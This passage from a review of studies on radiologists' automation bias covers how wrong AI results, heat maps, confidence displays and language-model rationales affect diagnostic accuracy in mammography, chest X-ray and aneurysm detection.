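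In the first session the radiologists had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read it aloud over a video link. One of the researchers had chosen all the results, though the radiologists believed they were testing a different AI program each time. Of these results, 78 were right, 4 were "Normal" for a patient with cancer, and 8 were "Abnormal" for a healthy patient.

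In each of the three AI sessions, the experimenter told the radiologists either that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file or that it would not. In one session, a box also outlined the suspicious area whenever the result was "Abnormal".

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "Normal" | Unneeded CT scans when it wrongly said "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
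| Result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Alone (first row), the radiologists almost never missed these four cancers, so nearly all the misses in the other rows were due to over-reliance on the AI. The cancers were also therefore easy to see, and a good tool would probably not have missed them. The eight healthy X-rays were ambiguous even without the AI, so the AI accounts for about 35 of the 86 points in the second column.

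Radiologists ordered fewer unneeded scans when they thought nobody would keep the AI's result (*p* = 0.03), perhaps because there would be no record of a disagreement. They also missed fewer cancers when a box marked the area the AI found suspicious (*p* = 0.04). This is odd because X-rays that the AI wrongly called normal had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images, leaving radiologists more attention for the ones without boxes. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, so familiarity may also explain the result.

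Both differences also amount to only a few readings. The researchers excluded one of the six radiologists, who hadn't fully believed the cover story, leaving 20 readings of the four cancers in each session. The fall from 33.0 to 20.7 percent is therefore two or three readings, and the fall from 86.0 to 80.5 percent is about two readings in 40. The harm from wrong results is much larger than the effect of either remedy, and the evidence for the harm is much stronger.

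### False alarms from an aneurysm detector

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested readers with results from a commercial detector, mdbrain version 4, including errors it had actually made. The 20 MRI scans of brain arteries came from a Munich practice that uses the software routinely. Ten of the scans had at least one false alarm, typically a harmless loop or branching point that resembles an aneurysm.

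Nine radiologists read every scan twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had the AI for about half of the scans, so a general change between sessions could not be mistaken for an effect of the AI. They rated each artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The second column of the table shows how often they gave a 1 at the site of a false alarm.

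| Readers (three in each group) | Rated "certainly no aneurysm", without and with AI | Sensitivity per aneurysm | Specificity per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a year of neuroradiology | 19 and 7 of 30 | 69% to 100% | 81% to 66% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 and 14 of 30 | 97% to 97% | 70% to 79% |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 and 19 of 30 | 94% to 97% | 88% to 94% |

The false alarms influenced the beginners most. With the AI, they also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false alarms, up from 9 without it. But the beginners also benefited most from the AI, finding every aneurysm with it after missing nearly a third without it. Their specificity across all the scans fell, but the drop was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20).

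Every reader group was faster with the AI, by 43 seconds per scan on average. Many readers said they assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and few worried about aneurysms it might miss. The experiment included no aneurysms that the AI missed, so it could not test whether that confidence was dangerous.

### An AI set for ordinary screening

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used an AI's actual results, without inventing errors or selecting for them. The mammograms came from 758 women screened at the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden between 2010 and 2013, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists followed the Swedish screening procedure, in which two people read each exam separately and any exam that either one flags goes to a discussion.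 They read the exams first without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's Insight MMG.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women, so correct decisions overall rose from 562 to 610 of 758.

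The original screeners and the study radiologists had very different results on the same women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the study and became more willing to flag an exam. The AI had a cut-off of 40 out of 100, chosen in an earlier study to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. Seeing its results moved the radiologists back toward ordinary screening standards. They withdrew far more flags than they added (66 withdrawn and 2 added for one reading position, 102 and 4 for the other), and between 62 and 69 percent of the withdrawals were correct.

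The fall in sensitivity from 81 to 75 percent depends heavily on the test set. The original screeners had a sensitivity of 61 percent, below the AI's 69 percent, so moving toward the AI's standard might have helped them find more cancers.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two effects that researchers call automation bias. In the first, the reader's threshold for flagging a case moves toward the AI's, so missed cancers and false alarms change in opposite directions. In the second, the reader repeats the AI's errors, both missed cancers and false alarms. Their results fit the first pattern, and Bernstein and colleagues' results fit the second. The first can be useful if the AI's threshold is well chosen.

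The radiologists resisted the AI more when they had seen strong evidence themselves. In the first reading position, they withdrew 30 percent of the flags they had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, but only 2 of the 106 they had rated 4 or 5. Smaller cancers and subtle signs, such as a slight distortion of the breast tissue, were the most likely to go from found to missed.

### Cancers that the AI missed

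*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) examined how experienced readers respond to a real AI tool's errors. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit's software, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

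The researchers chose the 60 mammograms based on the AI's results, which they checked against pathology or three years of follow-up. The AI was wrong on 28, missing the cancer in 14 and marking a healthy breast in another 14. It correctly marked the cancer in 26 and nothing in the other 6.

For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent (ten cancers) when they read alone to 39 percent (five or six) with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a *p*-value of 0.002 for this difference. If the test compared the ten readers' scores in the usual exact way, 0.002 is the lowest value it can produce, which means all ten readers did worse with the AI.

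For the 14 false alarms, the readers did better with the AI. Their median specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent (*p* = 0.004), which means they correctly cleared five or six of the 14 healthy women instead of three. They would still have recalled most of these women. Recalling that share of all healthy women would overwhelm a real screening programme, so either these mammograms must have looked unusually suspicious or the readers must have guessed that the set contained many cancers.

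The AI round always came second, and no group read the mammograms twice without AI. In the AI round, readers missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, as they would have if they had simply become less willing to recall women. The Swedish readers' results shifted in the same direction with software from the same company. Some of the 32-point fall may therefore reflect a general shift toward caution about recalls rather than a response to the missing mark on each cancer. A fall that large on cancers the readers could mostly see for themselves would still be a serious problem.

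### What the readers looked at

Eye trackers record fixations, the short pauses during which the eye takes in detail. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it (*p* = 0.03). On the false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it (*p* < 0.01). When the AI was right, its results did not change how the readers' eyes moved.

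*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' interpretation that readers searched with less effort when the AI failed to highlight the right area. The changes are in the expected direction but small. The rate of fixations fell by 6 percent, while the number of cancers found fell by nearly half.

A reader can miss a cancer because they never look near it, or because they look at it and decide it is harmless. Either mistake could be more likely when the AI leaves the image unmarked. Fixations per second over a whole mammogram can't distinguish between the two, and the drop in that rate is probably too small to explain most of the misses. The time each reader spent looking at the cancer itself would be better evidence.

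Readers did not always do worse when they looked less, either. According to the study's abstract, their fixations were shorter on the false alarms, where their performance improved. AuntMinnie and Pesapane instead report shorter fixations on the missed cancers, and Pesapane writes that the visual search itself contracted.

An earlier experiment found that a narrower search can help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists from 10 institutions as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They used a commercial AI system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

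| | Without AI | With AI | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.97 | <0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |

With AI support, the radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent longer on the lesions, and their accuracy improved. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Jessie Gommers says a low AI score probably reassured radiologists and let them move faster through normal cases, while a high score made them look again.

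The results of the two mammography studies can be reconciled because they cover different sets of cases. Gommers and colleagues averaged over all their cases, while the 71 and 39 percent figures come only from cancers that the AI missed. If radiologists concentrate on the areas the AI marks, they will find more of the cancers in those areas and fewer of the cancers elsewhere, so their average performance will depend on how often the AI is right.

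The habit may not carry over to every kind of image. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a January 2026 pilot study with three radiologists reading chest X-rays, found that when the software showed boxes, they reached the lesion sooner and looked at it for longer, but also took more time overall and viewed more of the lungs.

### Missed disease and false alarms

The table compares how often readers were right when the AI was wrong. For Bernstein and colleagues, it uses the session in which the AI result stayed in the file and the image had no box.

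| Study | AI missed the disease: without and with AI | AI raised a false alarm: without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues (CAD) | 46% and 21% | Not compared here |
| Bernstein and colleagues (invented results) | 97% and 67% | 49% and 14% |
| Taib and colleagues (Lunit) | 71% and 39% | 21% and 39% |

All three studies found that readers miss more disease when the AI misses it. The studies conflict on false alarms. False alarms badly misled the chest X-ray readers and somewhat misled the beginners in the aneurysm study, but the UK screening readers did better with them than without them.

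A common explanation is that readers can check a false alarm by looking at the marked spot and deciding that it is harmless, whereas a missing mark gives them nothing to examine. This is plausible for experienced readers, but a location alone was evidently not enough in the chest X-ray experiment. The box showed radiologists where to look, and they still ordered unneeded scans for 80.5 percent of the false alarms.

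The scores on the marks may matter more. AuntMinnie reproduces one of the false alarms from the UK study, a normal mammogram with marks that scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an abnormality on it without the AI, and two did so with the AI. The researchers count this as a false alarm because the software displayed marks. But the Swedish study used software from the same company with a cut-off of 40, and the same scores there would have made the AI's result correctly negative.

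Readers who cleared this woman may have taken the score of 35 as reassurance and followed it, rather than resisting a wrong AI. If many of the 14 false alarms had such low scores, the UK readers relied on the AI in both groups of cases but were misled in only one. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw only the word "Abnormal", with no score to show how strong the suspicion was.

Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers reduce missed cancers first, since readers can dismiss false alarms. Lowering the cut-off would be the simplest way to do this, but it adds marks, and readers took longer on mammograms with more marks. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. If low scores helped readers dismiss false alarms, a manufacturer that removed the scores to simplify the display could make false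 alarms harder to dismiss.

### Deference to machines and to people

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2021 experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. None of the experiments above tested whether readers would have followed a colleague's wrong opinion just as readily.

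In breast screening, the second reader may correct an AI's mistakes more readily than another radiologist's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, from January 2026, used mammograms from 220 women, 95 of them with cancer. Either a radiologist or a commercial AI, Breast-SlimView, gave the first opinion, and one of four other radiologists could then accept, dismiss or add to it. The odds that the second reader overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI.

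The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot than a radiologist's, for example if it marked things that no radiologist would consider. The second readers didn't necessarily distrust machines, since in a random half of the cases they did not know whether the first reader was a person or the AI. The result also suggests that "automation bias" is sometimes the wrong name for what happens when a doctor follows a bad suggestion, since some of the effect would occur with any adviser.

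### Whether experience protects

In the experiment with invented BI-RADS categories, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. In the aneurysm study, false alarms swayed the beginners but not the neuroradiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a third experiment, by Pesapane and colleagues, in which wrong AI results misled the least experienced readers in 41.7 percent of cases and the most experienced in 30.0 percent.

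But Yu and colleagues found that years of experience did not predict who gained from CheXpert. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an experiment with planted errors can measure how well someone resists a wrong result, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of right and wrong results together.

Suppose an AI is right in 90 percent of cases. A junior reader gains 5 points of accuracy when it is right and loses 45 when it is wrong, while a senior reader gains 2 and loses 18. The AI's errors hurt the junior's accuracy far more, but the net effect is zero for both readers (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 45, and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 18). The beginners in the aneurysm study showed a somewhat similar pattern, as they gained a lot of sensitivity and probably lost specificity.

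The studies also grouped readers by experience differently. The aneurysm beginners had spent less than a year in neuroradiology, and the very experienced mammogram readers had worked for more than 15 years on average. Yu and colleagues divided their radiologists at six years, which puts someone with seven years' experience in the same group as someone with 30. Such a split could easily hide a difference between novices and veterans.

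The groups in which experience seems to protect against wrong AI results are very small, with five very experienced radiologists in one study and three in another. One or two unusually independent people could account for much of the difference. In the Swedish study, readers in one position withdrew 41 percent of their flags and those in the other withdrew 21 percent, but we can't tell whether experience reduced withdrawals because the paper is inconsistent about which position had the more experienced reader.

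Experience may protect mainly against false alarms. All the errors in the aneurysm study were false alarms. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced readers followed suggestions that were too high more than the others did. Their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. The UK screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience, but with AI they still missed nearly half of the cancers they could find without it. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser also notes that these readers judged false alarms well but missed cancers.

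This would make sense if experience mainly teaches readers to recognize harmless things that look suspicious. That skill helps when the AI flags one of them, but it is less useful when the AI flags nothing and the reader has to decide how hard to keep looking. The idea still needs a direct test, because the UK study had no group of beginners, who might have done even worse on the cancers the AI missed.

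Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result seems to give readers little protection against AI errors, although Pesapane recommends the habit as the easiest defence available. In his group's experiment, readers who saw a wrong AI result first followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they gave their own answer first, they still changed a correct answer to match the wrong AI in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). The second figure is unusually good evidence of over-reliance because the researchers knew that the readers' first answer had been right.

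### Error rates in the test set and at work

Sánchez concludes that the study with invented BI-RADS suggestions and the UK study show that wrong AI results can influence radiologists, but not how large the effect is in routine work. The main reason is that the AI was wrong unusually often. In the UK study, nearly one in four mammograms contained a cancer that the AI had missed. Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that about 0.4 percent of women screened in North America have breast cancer. If an AI missed three in ten of those cancers, a reader would see one such case in about 830 mammograms.

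Among 10,000 women, 40 would have cancer, and the AI would miss 12 of these cancers. If readers then found 39 percent of the 12 instead of 71 percent, they would miss about four more cancers because of the AI. They could make up for this if the AI helped them find four more of the 28 cancers it marked. A study made up largely of AI errors can measure well how many more cancers readers miss because of the AI, but how many more they find with its help is just as important to the women.

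The effect on each missed cancer could also be larger or smaller in clinical practice. In a test set with many errors, readers may notice that the AI is unreliable and become more cautious. In clinical practice they see long runs of correct results, and Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good tool might overlook a drop in its performance after a software update. Wolfe adds that people miss more targets in a visual search when targets are rare, with or without AI. The UK readers had little experience with AI, so they had not had time to grow complacent.

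However, an AI flag can be wrong more often in practice than in an experiment. Kim and colleagues assume that 2 percent of people have an aneurysm and that a detector has a sensitivity of 91.2 percent and a specificity of 83.5 percent. The detector would then raise a false alarm on about 16 percent of scans, compared with 50 percent in their experiment. But only about one in ten flagged scans would contain an aneurysm, while half of the flagged scans in the experiment had no false alarms. Someone who used the detector every day would have more reason to doubt a flag than the study's readers did, and more chances to learn to doubt it.

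No patient's care depended on any of these readings. Radiologists might be more careful when the consequences are real, but a full worklist could make them more willing to accept the AI's results. The chest X-ray readers often took part on days set aside for research or administration, when they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift. The aneurysm readers only had to look for aneurysms, whereas they would normally have to check the scan for other abnormalities too.

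Whether following the AI does harm overall depends on the judgment it replaces. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, a 2024 simulation using mammograms from the Australian state of Victoria, found that automation bias improved the results of a single reader but worsened those of a programme with several readers. The AI was less accurate than the several readers combined, and each reader who deferred to it removed some of the independent judgment that made the group more accurate.

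## Trials of explanations, confidence displays and written advice

Most readers in the studies of wrong AI results saw little more than a word, a category or a mark on the image. Developers have tried to help doctors recognize errors by also showing a map of the areas that influenced the network, the network's confidence, or a written argument for its diagnosis.

An aid such as an explanation or a confidence display might help doctors tell when the AI is right, so that they accept more of its correct results and fewer of its wrong ones. Or it might only make the AI more convincing, so that they accept more of both. If the AI is usually right, average accuracy rises either way. Only a trial that reports doctors' responses to correct and wrong AI results separately can show which happened.

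### How software makes a heat map

A neural network for images works in layers. Each layer contains a set of grids called feature maps, and each feature map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Grad-CAM, the common method behind many heat maps, usually starts from the last layer that still has such grids:

1. For each feature map, the software calculates how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if the values in that map rose slightly. The average over all positions is the map's weight.
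2. At each position, it multiplies the value in every feature map by that map's weight and adds up the results.
3. It replaces negative totals with zero, stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

Suppose a network that detects pneumonia has only two feature maps. One responds to hazy white patches and has a weight of +0.5, and the other responds to the edges of ribs and has a weight of −0.2. A position where the first map has a value of 4 and the second a value of 1 has a total of 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, so it gets a strong colour. A position where the values are 1 and 6 has a total of −0.7, so it gets no colour.

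Each step loses information. A network that takes 320 by 320 pixel images may have a final grid of only 10 by 10 positions, so each position covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to outline a small nodule. The third step removes all the evidence against the diagnosis. Many displays also rescale every map so that its highest value appears red, whether the predicted chance of disease is 95 percent or 5 percent.

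How much a heat map reveals about an error depends on the error's cause. If the network based its diagnosis on a metal marker at the edge of the X-ray, the colour will lie outside the lungs, and a radiologist can see that something is wrong. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes how DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps, among other methods, to examine COVID-19 models for this kind of fault. But if the network used the right part of the image and still classified it wrongly, the map will look much like the map for a correct result. And if the network failed to detect a disease, there may be no map, or one with no colour where the disease is.

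*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports a similar limit for a system that classifies how far a cancer has spread. An explanation that highlighted lesions let radiologists check each lesion, but not how the system got from the lesions to a stage.

### Heat maps that showed the fault

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps helped clinicians notice AI errors that the maps should have exposed. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

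Each clinician was assigned two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Malcom and Smith describe one of the biased models in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university. The model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. That is about as clear a sign as a heat map can give that a model is using the wrong evidence.

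| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0 percent without AI. With the biased model, heat maps raised accuracy by about two points, which was not significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have undone more than half of the harm or none of it. With the standard model they added 1.5 points, which is also small given the uncertainty. The trial therefore did not show that heat maps help clinicians reject wrong results, and it gives only weak evidence that they help clinicians use right ones.

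To benefit from the heat map, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bone, know that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that the model was probably responding to age. That is a lot to do while diagnosing a patient. The participants were general hospital clinicians. Radiologists might do better because they are used to asking which part of an image supports a diagnosis.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarizes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons and 25 brain MRI scans, in which heat maps helped little. The surgeons' accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not significant, even though the surgeons used the heat maps last, when they had the most practice. The maps came from SmoothGrad, which adds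 random noise to many copies of an image and averages the resulting maps.

Results for explanations in general are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, includes 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In two of the reviewed studies, trust fell when the AI explained wrong advice, as it should if an explanation is useful.

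A newer approach is to build a network whose explanation is part of its calculation rather than reconstructed afterwards. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* tested one on photographs of the retina for early diabetic eye disease. The researchers chose the images so that the model was wrong on a quarter of them, and report that it made clinicians faster and more accurate. The overall gain in accuracy doesn't show whether clinicians rejected more of the wrong predictions or accepted more of the correct ones.

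### Boxes and example images

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared two other kinds of explanation in 2022 and published the results in *Radiology* in November 2024. They recruited 220 US doctors, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were residents. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from "ChestAId", an invented AI tool that gave the right diagnosis for six and a wrong one for two.

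One group saw boxes on the X-ray marking the areas that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own.

| | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors correct when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Doctors correct when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

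Doctors accepted right advice more often when they saw boxes. The boxes made no detectable difference to how often they rejected wrong advice, but each doctor saw only two wrong results, so the experiment could have missed a small one. Doctors also agreed with the tool more quickly with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification.

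An aid that works mainly by persuasion can still be useful. Even if the 2.5-point loss on wrong advice is real, boxes would give better average accuracy than example images for any tool that is right more than a quarter of the time, although doctors who see the boxes would be no better at catching the tool's errors.

No group received advice without an explanation, and the doctors did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the low scores with wrong advice can't all be attributed to over-reliance. For example, only 54 percent of the doctors were correct on an X-ray with a rib fracture even when the tool gave correct advice.

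Gaube and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of adding marks to an X-ray, but all the advice in their experiment was correct, so it could test only whether doctors accepted correct advice. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that doctors from internal and emergency medicine became more accurate, while radiologists improved slightly but not significantly and became more confident. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, where some AI results were wrong, the boxes reduced the number of readings that missed a cancer by only two or three.

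### What a stated confidence has to do

Many AI models, including several on RadLE 2.0, are often confident when they are wrong. Even if a tool's confidence falls when it is wrong, accuracy improves only if the doctor does better than the tool on the cases the tool marks as uncertain.

Suppose an AI tool is right in 85 of 100 cases. It labels 70 results "reliable", of which five are wrong, and 30 "uncertain", of which ten are wrong. A radiologist who accepts every reliable result and reads the other 30 cases without the AI accepts the five errors and gets 65 cases right in the first group. If the radiologist is right on 80 percent of the uncertain cases, the total is 89, four more than the AI got right. But the uncertain cases are probably hard for people too, and if the radiologist is right on only 60 percent of them, the total is 83, two fewer than the AI.

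A confidence figure can also influence doctors even when it carries no information. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, the tool displayed a random confidence between 65 and 94 percent, regardless of whether its advice was right. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the figure was low, while the other doctors did so only if it was high. The figure had no significant effect on the doctors' confidence in their diagnoses.

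At the RSNA meeting that ended on December 3, 2026, Kim, Bahl and colleagues presented a display for mammograms with the same purpose as the labels in the example. It sorts the AI's results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone in which radiologists should rely on their own assessment. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports the results.

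| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reading | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with the three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. Specificity and AUROC did not differ significantly. (Hall's summary gives the sensitivity with the zones as 93 percent.)

The researchers apparently tested the display on readers as well as on the model, since they compared it with unassisted reading. Hall doesn't give the number of readers or mammograms, but the test was probably small, because Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, said that larger reader studies are needed. The mammograms were also very different from those in ordinary screening, because a negative predictive value of 66.4 percent means that about a third of the women whom the unassisted readers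 cleared had cancer.

If the result holds up, the zones helped readers find more cancers. Readers may have accepted more of the AI's correct positives, or they may have become more distrustful of its false negatives. Sensitivity over all the cases doesn't show which happened, so the display has not yet been shown to reduce over-reliance, which is the purpose Bahl describes.

Dutch researchers used the model's uncertainty to decide which mammograms a radiologist needs to read. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that, on more than 40,000 past exams, the method would have reduced radiologists' workload by 38 percent without changing the recall rate or the number of cancers detected. The researchers calculated this retrospectively, so it doesn't show how radiologists would respond to a confidence display.

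Their best measure of uncertainty was entropy, which for a yes/no probability *p* is:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy equals 1 when *p*, the model's probability, is 50 percent, 0.47 at 90 percent and 0.08 at 99 percent. Because it is calculated from that probability, it can't reveal a confident error. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes such an error in a 52-year-old woman with an early cancer in the milk ducts. The model would not have recalled her, and the method classed its prediction as certain. The first radiologist had also rated the breast normal, and only the second found the suspicious calcifications.

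Confident errors do less damage when the tool makes few errors overall. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI model for slides of lung tissue. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and 12 readings, or one for every ten wrong predictions, met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong result. Pathologists were more accurate with the model than without it at every level of model confidence, but the trial compared only AI with no AI, so it can't show whether knowing the confidence helped them.

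### Written reasons from language models

Language models can give a reason for a diagnosis, whereas a box marked on the image or a confidence percentage does not. If the text describes a nodule with an irregular edge, a radiologist can check the image for one. But the stated reason may not describe how the model reached the diagnosis, and a model can write an equally fluent argument for a wrong answer.

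Song and colleagues tested the effect of such arguments in a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* reports that they first read the cases alone and then, in a second session, with suggestions and rationales from one of two randomly assigned set-ups. In the accurate set-up, GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76 percent of cases. In the inaccurate one, GPT-4o worked from the images and was right in 27 percent.

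The comparison can't establish that the written descriptions caused the rise from 27 to 76 percent, because the two set-ups also used different models. AuntMinnie nonetheless credits the descriptions with the rise.

Better rationales made readers more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. The odds ratio was 0.79 for rejecting a correct suggestion and 1.71 for accepting a wrong one. Readers were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion if they had more expertise (odds ratio 0.54) or more confidence in their own reading (0.80). For a reader with an even chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, better rationales would raise that chance to 63 percent, and greater expertise would lower it to 35 percent.

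One of the study's cases was a 50-year-old woman with a mass in the chest wall. GPT suggested synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, and described a well-defined nodule that took up contrast dye strongly and unevenly. Four of five readers accepted this diagnosis, but she had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura. The description was probably convincing because much of it was true of the image, but a feature that is equally common in two diseases doesn't help a reader choose between them. In another case, three of five readers had missed a fungal infection called mucormycosis, and all five diagnosed it correctly after reading a similar rationale from the model.

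Song and colleagues also found that readers used the suggestions better when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82), though this link was weaker for experts. Some of the link may not come from the readers' judgment. If a model is right more often when it is confident, a reader who simply agrees with it will be right more often too.

RT Medical recommends that readers record their own diagnosis before they consult the model. The study didn't compare this order with others, because everyone read the cases alone first. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, answering first gave little protection against the AI's errors.

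### The format of the explanation

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomised 101 US radiologists to one of four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, working from a CT or MRI image and a short description. One group worked alone. The other three received advice from GPT-4, each in a different form: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument. The researchers left the model's errors in the advice.

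| Advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (*p* = 0.150) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points (*p* = 0.446) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | +12.2 points (*p* = 0.001) | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

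Step-by-step arguments clearly improved radiologists' accuracy, but the evidence that they helped radiologists reject wrong results is weak. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the arguments help doctors identify and correct the model's errors, yet radiologists in their study followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the argument as with the diagnosis alone. Some of the 12-point gain in accuracy probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on one more case in 20 when it wrote out its steps. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the argument no longer had a significant advantage, though a statistical model that adjusted for correctness still showed an advantage.

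When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to keep other possibilities in mind. But GPT-4 was wrong on more cases in this format, and perhaps these were cases that radiologists also find hard. The researchers counted any match with the model's wrong diagnosis, even if the radiologist would have made the same diagnosis without it.

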